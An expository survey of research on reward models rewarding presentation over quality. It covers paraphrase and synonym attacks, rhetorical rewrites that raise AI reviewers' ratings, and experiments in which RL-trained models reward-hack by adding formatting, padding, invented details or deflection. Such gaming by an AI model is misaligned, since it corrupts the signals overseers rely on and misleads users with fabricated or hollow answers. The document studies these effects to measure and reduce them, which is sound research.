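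Researchers met this problem earlier in studies that replaced words with synonyms to make text classifiers fail. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that the usual filters for meaning and grammar were "highly insufficient" for catching invalid replacements. It also found that methods that took replacements from WordNet, a database of words grouped by meaning, did not check which sense of a word the sentence used.

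Entailment is a better check. The experimenter uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and runs it in both directions. The rewrite has lost nothing if the original follows from it, and has added or strengthened nothing if it follows from the original. Suppose the honey rewrite had dropped "usually". It would pass the first test, because "solid honey is safe" implies that it is usually safe, but fail the second, because "usually safe" doesn't imply "safe".

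Testing each claim separately helps an automatic check catch rewrites that changed the content. Cen and colleagues had two experts label 400 rewrites and compared the labels with the results of their claim-by-claim check, which combines entailment with explicit rules for things like dates and quantities. The check accepted 210 rewrites, of which the experts rejected 40. A version that judged each rewrite as a whole accepted 278, of which the experts rejected 110.

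Even the better version let through 40 of the 220 invalid rewrites, or 18%. How much this matters depends on how often the rewriter produces invalid output. If 5% of its output is invalid and the check has the same error rates, only about 1% of the accepted rewrites will be invalid. But the error rates may well be higher on other material. Cen and colleagues tested single-sentence claims and trained the claim extractor on similar ones, whereas chat answers are longer and their claims often depend on each other.

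A general-purpose language model can also act as the checker. It can take the question into account and explain its objections, and it is stricter when asked to list every addition, loss and change in certainty or scope than when asked whether two texts are similar. It can also make mistakes when listing claims. In the AtomEval study, GPT-4.1 got the claims right in 260 of 400 test cases, compared with 376 for the specially trained tool. Newer models may do better, and an experimenter can test one by deleting "usually" or its equivalent from 50 good rewrites and counting how many of the deletions it catches.

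### What to ask human readers

Human readers are the reference for all these automatic checks, but they can also give misleading answers when asked the wrong question. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to studies that had asked people how "similar" two texts were, because two sentences that differ by a single word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They proposed instead asking how far people agree that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4.

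Two well-known synonym methods averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below that score, although their developers claimed to preserve meaning. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then tightened the automatic filters to match human judgement. The share of texts on which the better-scoring method could change a classifier's verdict fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the apparent fragility therefore disappeared under a reasonable standard for edits. The stricter filters probably removed some valid edits too, so we can't attribute the whole fall to changed meanings. Even the stricter method's showcase example changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which a claim-by-claim reading would reject because it changes the scope.

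An indirect question can also be too lenient. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had people label the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym replacement, and counted the meaning as preserved if the label stayed the same. But a review can stay negative while its complaints change completely. Even by this lenient test, the labels stayed the same for only 71% of the examples that a search had selected because the replacement changed the classifier's prediction, compared with 85% of ordinary examples.

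That gap matters when someone generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score. If changing the content tends to raise scores, invalid rewrites will be overrepresented among those kept. Suppose that 2.25% of rewrites are invalid, the rate GPT-5 mini flagged, and that an invalid rewrite always beats a valid one. With 16 independent rewrites per answer, the chance that at least one is invalid is 1 − 0.9775<sup>16</sup>, or about 31%. A pool that is almost 98% valid could therefore produce winners that are only 69% valid. This is the worst case, but it shows why a random sample from the pool is a poor guide to the validity of the rewrites that end up in the results.

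The best approach is to run the automatic checks on every rewrite before scoring any. Human readers can then check the winning rewrites, mixed with a random sample of the others. They shouldn't know which are which, because they may look harder for a reason to reject a rewrite if they know its score rose a lot.

### Longer and vaguer answers about exercise

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one attribute of an answer at a time to test whether reward models share people's preferences. They write that an edit should ideally change only that attribute and leave alone the core aspects of the answer that would affect its score. They give a sample pair of answers for each of five attributes, all to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

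The original answer in the length pair says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version specifies aerobic exercise, such as jogging or cycling, for at least 30 minutes a day. It also adds resistance training and replaces reduced stress with reduced cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. It hedges more too, saying that people "may experience" better heart health where the original says exercise "improves" it. The instruction to the rewriter was to make the answer longer but "change *nothing* else". A rewriter can do that with padding and repetition, but a language model that tries to write a good longer answer will add new content.

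In the vagueness pair, the original answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The rewrite says only that exercise helps with weight and supports health. The rewriter dropped the specific claims because it was instructed to give a broader answer with less detail. Making an answer vaguer changes what it claims, so a content-preserving rewrite can't add vagueness.

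The list pair comes closest to the standard. Its rewrite puts the original sentence's three benefits in a numbered list, but it also changes "benefits include" to "the benefits are", which makes a few examples read as a complete list. Changing "are" back to "include" would fix this.

We can't use Bharadwaj and colleagues' length and vagueness pairs to tell whether a reward model scores presentation too highly, because the two answers in a pair can differ in content. If the longer exercise answer scores higher, the reason may be its advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, which someone who asked about exercise might well want. The printed samples may be simpler than the answers in the experiment, and Bharadwaj and colleagues can still compare reward models with people's choices when the content differs.

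## Measuring the reward gain and finding its cause

RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it ranks the better answer higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these items in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, then counted how often ten leading models still ranked the pairs correctly. Seven of the models score each answer, and the other three are language models that choose between the two answers.

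Most of the changes alter both answers in a pair in the same way. Some are mechanical, such as putting spaces around every punctuation mark. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or translation into Spanish and back. In another, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases the question and both answers.

One of the changes exposes a shortcut in RewardBench's maths items. The correct answer always has its final result in a box and the wrong one always has it under a heading, so a model could rank the pairs without checking any maths. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, the largest drop of any model. Eight of the others lost between 2 and 19 percentage points, and one gained a point.

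Paraphrasing lowered the leading models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. A standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves lost 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of question. They checked only a few of the paraphrases by hand, so part of these drops may come from paraphrases that changed the content. The most misleading changes, which were designed to confuse the models, lowered several models' accuracy to below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

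### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues also tried a repair. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer in their training data, and trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\big(r(y) - t\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(r(y) - r(\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here *t* is the target score for answer *y*, *ỹ* is the paraphrase, and λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. They mostly used a weight of 10. These are the results on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with the trickier conversations:

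| | Standard training | Trained for equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original items | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy on the altered items | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Drop, all changes | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Drop, paraphrases only | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |

The repair roughly halved the overall drop, but a little over half of that improvement came from the model doing worse on the original items, where it lost 4.2 points. It gained 3.6 points on the altered items. Its drop on paraphrases hardly changed, even though it was trained on paraphrases. The repair worked better on ordinary chat, where the paraphrase drop shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4.

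Training a reward model to score paraphrases equally also assumes that wording never affects quality, which is false. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the paraphraser to keep the original style. With freer rewrites, the same method could teach a reward model to ignore improvements in clarity.

To test whether the repair led to better answers, they used the standard and repaired reward models to choose among 64 candidate answers and, in another experiment, to choose answers for further training. In the most favourable setting, the repaired model's answers won 59% of comparisons with the standard model's.

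No people judged these comparisons; the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges of this kind agreed well with people. To check that the result wasn't just due to the judge favoring longer answers, they looked only at pairs of nearly equal length. The repaired model won 58%, 57% and 52% of those comparisons in three settings. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% could easily be chance. The repair probably helped a little according to this judge, but we don't know whether readers would have noticed.

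### Why a changed ranking isn't a reward gain

It is tempting to cite these accuracy drops as evidence that rewriting raises reward. They don't show that. A correct ranking reverses when the worse answer's reward gain exceeds the better answer's by more than the original gap between them:

$$\Delta R_{\text{worse}} - \Delta R_{\text{better}} > r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}$$

Only the difference between the two gains matters, so both can be negative. In this invented example, two rewriters each reword the same pair of answers:

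| | Better answer | Worse answer | Ranking | Average reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.0 | 1.5 | Correct | |
| After rewriter A | 2.8 | 2.3 | Correct | +0.8 |
| After rewriter B | 1.2 | 1.4 | Reversed | −0.45 |

The reward model passes a ranking test on rewriter A's versions and fails it on rewriter B's, even though rewriter A is the one who has found a way to raise scores without changing the content. A ranking test can't detect a style that adds 0.8 to every score, because the order stays the same.

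Wu and colleagues sensibly used rankings rather than scores, because a lower score after a rewrite might be fair. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but arguably makes it worse. Adding them to both answers should not change which ranks higher, whatever their effect on quality. The method finds errors without measuring quality, so it can't estimate the backed share.

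An accuracy drop also understates the instability, because a reversal can turn a wrong ranking into a right one. For one model, adding a meaningless phrase to the end of every text raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, which is not an improvement in judgement. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes shifted the scores a great deal but barely affected accuracy.

Their raw scores do contain one clear reward gain. When they swapped the maths formats, the wrong answers' scores rose and the correct answers' scores fell. A wrong number is no more useful in a box than under a heading, so the share of that gain backed by quality is presumably close to 0. They conclude that the models had overfitted to the formats.

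### Measuring the gain directly

An experimenter should average the reward gain over many answers. Suppose 200 rewrites gain 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07, so the average gain is clearly positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.44. Yet if the gains are roughly normal, about 38% of the rewrites score lower than their originals. The spread is worth reporting as well as the average, because in this example the average gain is a poor guide to whether rewriting will raise the score of any one answer.

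To compare models, Wu and colleagues used the logistic function to map raw scores into the range from 0 to 1. This makes graphs readable but distorts gains. A rise in raw score from 0 to 0.8 becomes a rise of 0.19, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.8 becomes only 0.06, although the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 69% preference for the higher-scoring response in both cases. Calculations of the backed share should therefore use the raw scores.

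We still can't tell from an average gain which part of the new presentation caused it. If a language model makes answers more formal and their scores rise, the cause may be the formality, or it may be the corrected spelling and smoother sentences that language models tend to introduce even when not asked.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the average effect of one attribute on the reward model's score, with everything else about the answer held fixed. It compares three ways of estimating this effect.

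The naive approach is to take existing answers, without rewriting them, and subtract the average score of the informal ones from that of the formal ones. If the formal answers are also better researched, the difference includes the reward for research, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't remove that part.

With a single rewrite, the experimenter deals with that problem by comparing each answer with a version of itself. The experimenter asks a language model to make an informal answer formal and change nothing else. The research in the answer stays the same, but the difference in scores also includes the effect of any other tidying the language model did.

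RATE adds another rewrite. The language model turns the formal version back into an informal one, and the experimenter compares the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out. Both have been through the rewriter, so both should be tidy. If *y* is an original without the attribute, *y*′ the rewrite that has it and *y*″ the rewrite back, the two estimates for that answer are

$$\text{single rewrite: } R(y') - R(y) \qquad\qquad \text{RATE: } R(y') - R(y'')$$

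If the original answer already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so RATE uses *R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′). The overall estimate averages the differences across all answers, whether or not the original had the attribute.

To see why the tidying drops out, split the reward into a part *a* that depends on the attribute and on features the rewriter never touches, and a part *b* that depends on the things it may tidy. The two rewrites then score

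$$R(y') = a_{\text{with}} + b' \qquad\qquad R(y'') = a_{\text{without}} + b''$$

Subtracting gives the effect of the attribute plus *b*′ − *b*″. The term *b*′ − *b*″ can be large for any one answer, but it averages zero across answers if the rewriter tidies the same way in both directions.

This derivation uses both of RATE's assumptions. One is that the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption would fail if a rewriter added headings whenever it lengthened an answer and removed them whenever it shortened one. RATE would then count the reward for headings as a reward for length.

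The other assumption is that the two parts of the reward add up. Suppose a reward model lowers the score more for spelling mistakes in formal answers than in chatty ones. RATE then measures the effect of formality in correctly spelled text, which differs from its effect in the originals. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is right on average and converges to the true value as the sample grows. They stress that the assumptions are sufficient conditions, and that the proof shows only that the method can work.

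### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues then tested the method on a case where they knew what the result should be. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. The true effect of a review's first letter on a reward model's score should be about zero.

One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o, told to make it start with a consonant, also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer of 0.

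Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelt words rose, while RATE stayed close to zero. In another test, of how length affects a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative, a single rewrite did nearly as well as RATE. The extra rewrite matters most when the original texts have flaws that correlate with the attribute.

On real reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also compared a reward model with a second one built to correct the first model's biases, including a bias towards length. According to RATE, the correction achieved less than it seemed to and may have introduced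 a penalty for complexity.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples from its length experiment, scored by the reward model ArmoRM, which gives small numbers. In these eight, the average estimated effect of being longer is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. Eight examples are far too few to settle anything, but they show how much the extra rewrite can correct the estimate.

One of the eight also shows a limit of the method. The original is a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives, beginning with "smaller form factors available". Lengthening it to explain each item raises the score from 0.134 to 0.174, and shortening it again lowers the score to 0.163, so about three quarters of the gain survives. But the shortened version still explains that the drives come in smaller sizes than hard disks and suit compact devices. Neither point is in the original, so what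 survives is partly added content. RATE corrects for unrequested changes without checking what they are, so a rewrite back needs the same content check as any other rewrite.

### The tidying counts too

In a hypothetical example of how RATE's result bears on the gap between reward and quality, an informal answer scores 2.0. The score rises to 3.0 when a language model makes the answer formal, then falls to 2.8 when the same model makes it informal again.

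| Comparison | Change in score | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original to formal rewrite | +1.0 | Formality and tidying |
| Informal rewrite to formal rewrite | +0.2 | Formality |
| Original to informal rewrite | +0.8 | Tidying |

This split is only a guess for a single answer, because the rewriter may have tidied more on one pass than on the other. If the same numbers are averages over several hundred answers, someone who wants to know whether the reward model favours formality should report 0.2 and discard the other 0.8.

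The 0.8 is relevant to our question, though. If both rewrites preserved the content, the tidying raised the score by changing only the presentation, and it raised it four times as much as the formality did. That gain may or may not reflect better quality.

RATE can't determine the backed share of the whole gain, because it uses only the reward model's scores. With the same scores, that share is 0.8 if readers like the tidier text as much as its score implies and are indifferent to formality, but 0.2 if they like the formality as much as its score implies and are indifferent to the tidying.

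So each part of the gain needs its own human check. Raters can compare the original with the informal rewrite to judge the tidying, and the informal rewrite with the formal one to judge the formality. Few people would probably prefer "smoe of my favorite stasr" in the misspelt film review, so at least some of those 2 points reflect a real improvement. There is less reason to reward extra polish in answers that were already clean.

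Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can change the score by a very different amount than removing it from answers that have it. A rewrite test usually adds something, so the relevant figure is the average score change among answers that originally lacked the attribute.

### Rewriting in opposite directions

Another way to keep tidying out of the comparison is to rewrite each original twice, in opposite directions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in both directions along six dimensions of rhetoric, and five AI reviewers rated the results. Including the originals and some more elaborate rewrites, there were 4,200 manuscripts. The rewriting and reviewing cost just over $29,000.

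An AI reviewer isn't a reward model, but its overall rating plays the same role as a reward model's score. These are the average changes from the original's rating, on a scale that goes up to 10:

| What the rewriter changed | Pushed up | Pushed down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Boldness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
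| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Some effects were larger than the averages. With the most responsive combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions, emphasizing the evidence more raised ratings by 0.93. The largest drop, 0.73, came from making claims about novelty more cautious. The share of papers rated 6 or more, which counts as acceptable, differed by 13 percentage points between the two directions of the evidence rewrite.

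If the upward and downward pushes are equally strong, the midpoint between their score changes gives a rough estimate of the effect of rewriting itself. Averaged over all six dimensions, it is about +0.01, so these papers gained almost nothing from being rewritten by a language model, perhaps because conference submissions are already tidy. With only the "pushed up" versions, an experimenter would have seen an average gain of 0.16 and couldn't have told whether the rhetoric or the tidying caused it.

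Some of the gain may have come from changes in content. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the methods, the reported values and the scientific meaning, and a program checked details such as citations and labels, but they didn't require each sentence to keep its meaning. It is therefore doubtful that two of the three strongest dimensions changed only the presentation, because a bolder claim may express more certainty and a broader one may cover more cases, even if the evidence in the paper would support both. Emphasis on evidence is closer to pure presentation, and it had the largest effect. Vocabulary and sentence structure, the clearest case of presentation, had almost no effect.

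### When the ratings fell

Rewriting didn't always raise ratings. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the reviewers, rated the one-dimension rewrites about 0.2 points lower than the originals on average. Its ratings fell by 0.14 when GPT-5.5 made all six favourable changes at once, but rose by 0.19 when Opus 4.8 made them. A gain measured with one rewriter and one reviewer may therefore not hold for another pair.

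The starting rating mattered even more. Putting more emphasis on the evidence raised the rating by an average of 1.05 for papers that a reviewer had first rated from 1 to 3, but lowered it by 0.19 for those first rated from 8 to 10. Li and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the limits of the scale and regression to the mean. A very high first rating is probably due in part to luck, so a new review of a new version is unlikely to be as favorable.

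The same thing can happen with a reward model, even one that always gives identical text the same score. Answers with unusually low scores tend to have wordings that the model underrates, so almost any rewording will raise their scores. An experimenter who tests rewrites only on low-scoring answers will find a reward gain that is little evidence of the effect of the rewrite's style. Choosing the originals without looking at their scores avoids this problem, and so does comparing two rewrites of the same original.

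Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, telling the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. The ratings of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effects of rewriting didn't consistently shrink. The papers ranked in nearly the same order under both sets of instructions (a correlation of 0.86), but their gains from rewriting were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Noise explains part of that low correlation, since most of the ratings come from a single review, but with or without it, the gain measured for a single paper is unreliable.

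The study's human ratings come from the conference's reviewers, who read the original submissions but not the rewrites. Li and colleagues can use these ratings to show that the pattern was much the same for strong and weak papers, but not to calculate a backed share, which requires human ratings of the rewrites too. Human experts might also rate a paper higher when it emphasizes its evidence more. The study therefore shows that AI reviewers respond to rhetoric, but it doesn't establish how much of that response, if any, is unwarranted.

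### Rewritten documents that gained nothing

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no gain in a search task. They took 4,000 pairs of a search query and a passage, divided equally among four levels of relevance. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the relevance of the originals and the rewrites. Slightly more of the rewrites landed at the lower levels, whereas a general preference among AI judges for AI-written text should have moved them up.

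They also scored the same pairs with RankT5, which is more similar to a reward model because it is trained to output a relevance score. Most scores barely changed, and the few that changed more went up about as often as down.

Several differences could explain why these rewrites gained nothing while some of the conference papers did gain. The rewriter was not told to make the passages more persuasive. Relevance is also narrower than the merit of a paper, since a passage either answers the query or doesn't, however well it reads. Finally, a scale with only four levels can hide small shifts.

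Balog and colleagues assumed that rewriting had left relevance unchanged, because human assessors in an earlier study had found this for the same method. They didn't have people judge the new rewrites. Their main result comes from one rewriter and one judge, both older models from the same family, and they limit their claim accordingly. The result is still good evidence against the idea that any rewrite by a language model will raise any automatic score.

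An average gain of zero doesn't make a reward model safe from rewrites, because someone can still make several versions and keep the highest-scoring one.

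## What happens when answers are selected or trained for reward

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimisation can exploit an error exposed by a rewrite only if the method can both produce the over-rewarded behaviour and favour it. For example, if a reward model rewards length, reinforcement learning can make answers longer, selection can keep the longest candidates, and automatic prompt-tuning can add an instruction to elaborate.

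### Which errors training exploits

For reinforcement learning, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, turned this condition into a formula. Give every possible answer *y* a number, its logit, so that the answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that number. In the simplest case they study, where answers have no features in common, training changes the logit at the rate

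$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

π(*y*) is the probability that the language model currently writes the answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is that answer's score, and r̄ is the average score of the answers the model writes.

Suppose that average is 1.2. A heavily formatted answer scores 2.0, but the language model writes it only once in 1,000 tries, so its logit grows at 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. A plain answer that scores 1.3 and is written 20% of the time grows at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, 25 times as fast. At first, training therefore mostly strengthens the plain answer, even though the formatted one scores much higher.

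Under the formula, an answer with a below-average score also becomes less likely, even if its score is too high. If a rewrite raises a poor answer's score from −2 to −1 and the average is 1.2, the scoring error on that answer is probably harmless in training. But the same style may also raise the scores of good answers, so an experimenter should test it on those before dismissing the error.

Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the result of training. But the threshold for being improbable enough gets exponentially stricter as training gets longer, so the guarantee is weak for long runs. The proofs also assume a simplified language model and a single question. In a real language model, making one answer with headings more likely tends to make headings more likely in other answers.

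They also tested whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicts how well training with it will go. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors likely to be harmless. It seems that someone has to run the optimisation to find out how a reward model's errors affect the result.

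### The gap during training

Wang and colleagues did this with language models and reward models built from small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. In place of people, they used two stronger reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, each with 8 billion parameters, and averaged their scores to get the gold reward. They expressed all scores in standard deviations across a common set of reference answers, so that gains in score and gold reward could be compared directly.

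The reinforcement learning runs paired each of two language models (Qwen and Llama) with each of two reward models (also Qwen and Llama), three times per pairing. Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, so a difference between them is unlikely to mean that one was simply better.

After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in gold reward. This unmatched share is the capture index, which equals one minus the backed share. At 41%, a language model whose score had risen by 2 standard deviations would have gained 1.18 in gold reward, leaving 0.82 unmatched.

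The gold reward levelled off without collapsing, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Its largest average drop from the peak was about 0.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the drift penalty.

A figure for the whole run doesn't show when the gap opened. In one run with the Qwen pairing, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The backed share was therefore 0.61 over the full run but roughly zero after step 370. Someone deciding when to stop training needs the backed share over the latest steps.

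Pairing a language model with a reward model from its own family didn't noticeably raise the capture index. But even before optimisation, reward models overrated answers from their own family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. So in a rewrite test, a Qwen rewriter could raise a Qwen reward model's score a little just by making the text sound like Qwen.

### Deleting one behaviour at a time

To find out why some scores were higher than the gold rewards justified, Wang and colleagues first looked for pairs of answers with nearly equal gold rewards but very different scores. A language model described the differences in 228 such pairs. Structured formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers appeared mostly in the higher-scoring answers.

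They then applied their eight deletion rules, one for each behaviour. Besides formatting, summaries, resource lists and disclaimers, the rules cover repeated sentences, restatements of the question, stock phrases and self-praise. If *u* is an answer's score minus its gold reward, then

$$\text{share of a behaviour} = \frac{\text{average fall in } u \text{ when a rule deletes it}}{\text{average rise in } u \text{ during training}}$$

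In an invented example, training raises *u* by 0.8. Deleting the formatting lowers the score by 0.38 and the gold reward by 0.10, so *u* falls by 0.28, and formatting accounts for 35% of the increase. Subtracting the drop in gold reward excludes any quality the formatting added, as measured by the gold models.

The rules barely affect length, so Wang and colleagues estimated length's share differently. At the same training step, the three runs of each pairing gave answers of different lengths to the same question. The researchers measured how much *u* rose with length across those answers, then multiplied that rate by how much answers had lengthened during training.

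| Language model | Reward model | Unbacked part of the gain | Share from formatting | Share from all eight rules | Share associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 4% at most | 6% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 4% at most | 9% | 22% |

(The last three columns are shares of the unbacked reward. They overlap, so they can't simply be added.)

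Under the Qwen reward model, formatting explains 35% of the unbacked reward with one language model and 8% with the other. Under the Llama reward model, formatting explains almost none of it, and resource lists account for about 5%. The two reward models had the same training data and the same accuracy, so a rewrite test on one reward model is a poor guide to another.

All eight rules together explain less than formatting alone does in the first row because deleting closing summaries widened the gap. Those summaries raised the gold reward more than they raised the reward model's score.

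In the Qwen pairing, formatting's share was −20% at step 100 and later rose to 35%. Best-of-n selection with the same models showed no reward from formatting that wasn't backed by quality, because it can only choose among answers the starting model already writes. So testing a reward model only by selecting among existing answers can miss an error that a model will learn to exploit in training.

The length figures are correlations, and longer answers may also contain more information. The Qwen language model trained against the Llama reward model had the largest share, and its average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens (word pieces). For both Qwen language models, extra length raised the gold reward about a third as much as it raised the score, but for the Llama language models it lowered the gold reward. Wang and colleagues guess that the extra text is elaboration in Qwen's answers and padding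 in Llama's.

Some evidence suggests that the same drift occurs outside these small experiments. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training. It then stayed level in a final stage that used checkable rewards and no reward model. These measurements don't establish whether the extra formatting left readers worse off.

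### What content-preserving edits miss

Wang and colleagues estimate that the eight rules and length together account for at most half of the unbacked reward. Part of the rest could still come from presentation, since no rule covers tone, word choice or the order of points. But their other tests found large errors in how the reward models score an answer's claims, and content-preserving rewrites cannot reveal those errors.

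They asked 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and 300 ordinary factual questions. An honest answer about the made-up law is that it can't be verified. A language model labelled the answers, and a check of 50 labels by hand found one borderline mistake.

| Language model | Correct on factual questions | Gave no answer to factual questions | Invented details about things that don't exist |
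|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The language models already invented many details before any training for reward, so the 97% and 100% reflect a smaller change than they suggest. Training with the Llama reward model changed their behavior more. Both language models learned to deflect, typically by explaining how to look the answer up, and one almost stopped answering factual questions. As a side effect, they invented fewer details.

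On the starting models' answers, the Qwen reward model scored answers with invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than answers that admitted uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them about 0.8 to 1.1 lower. A content-preserving rewrite can't expose this error, because it would have to replace the invented details with a statement like "I can't verify that this law exists", which changes the claims.

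Wang and colleagues also found that language models often agreed when a user suggested a wrong answer, and that training changed how often they did so by less than 9 percentage points. The gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for those answers, but the reward models scored them about the same as the rest. The reward models gave no extra points for agreeing, so Shang and colleagues' formula would not predict that training increases it.

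### Planting a taste for lists

We don't know why the Qwen reward model overrated formatting in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately put such an error into a reward model. They removed every pair that contained lists or bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. To test it, they paired each of 200 answers containing lists with a copy that had the list formatting removed. The reward model scored the version with the list higher in 51% of pairs, close to an even split.

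The experimenters then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other didn't. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the win rate for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%. These are win rates, not reward gains, but we know the extra preference came from labels the experimenters assigned without any reader's input.

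Zhang and colleagues next trained language models with the biased reward models, and the language models began using more lists and bold text. Both were most common with methods that repeatedly score new answers from the language model being trained. With 20,000 training pairs, one such method produced about as much formatting as a method using a fixed set of answers did with 60,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the format is easier for a language model than improving the content.

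Even the reward model with no planted bias made lists more common, although it had looked neutral on them in the edited pairs. It may have had a small bias that the 200 pairs didn't reveal, or answers with lists may have been better in other ways. A reward model can therefore pass an edit test for a feature, and optimisation can still change how often that feature appears.

They also tested existing reward models. ArmoRM, for instance, scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs. Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as their gold reward, so a language model that only learned to use more bold text would probably have seemed to improve in their results.

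Deleting all the formatted pairs from the training data removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on a set of difficult conversations from 71.4% to 64.4%. Adding a training term that separates formatting from the rest of the score worked better. It cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% without lowering accuracy on those conversations.

### Attempts to close the gap

More training data helped in Wang and colleagues' study. With best-of-64 selection, the capture index averaged 0.42 when the reward models had learned from 5,000 pairs. Four times as many pairs lowered it to 0.25, and sixteen times as many lowered it to 0.17. However, the gold reward had labelled those pairs, so more data taught the reward models to imitate the gold reward more closely. The result doesn't measure how much closer they got to what people want.

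Two common fixes did worse. One subtracted points for length. The other used two reward models from different families and took the lower score, on the theory that they wouldn't both overrate the same answer. Two language-model judges compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's:

| Training against | Judged better than the starting model | Gold reward | Capture index | Average length in tokens |
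|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 66.6% | 1.67 | 0.41 | 424 |
| One reward model with a length penalty | 60.4% | 1.27 | 0.60 | 152 |
| The lower of two scores | 61.4% | 1.78 | 0.22 | 728 |

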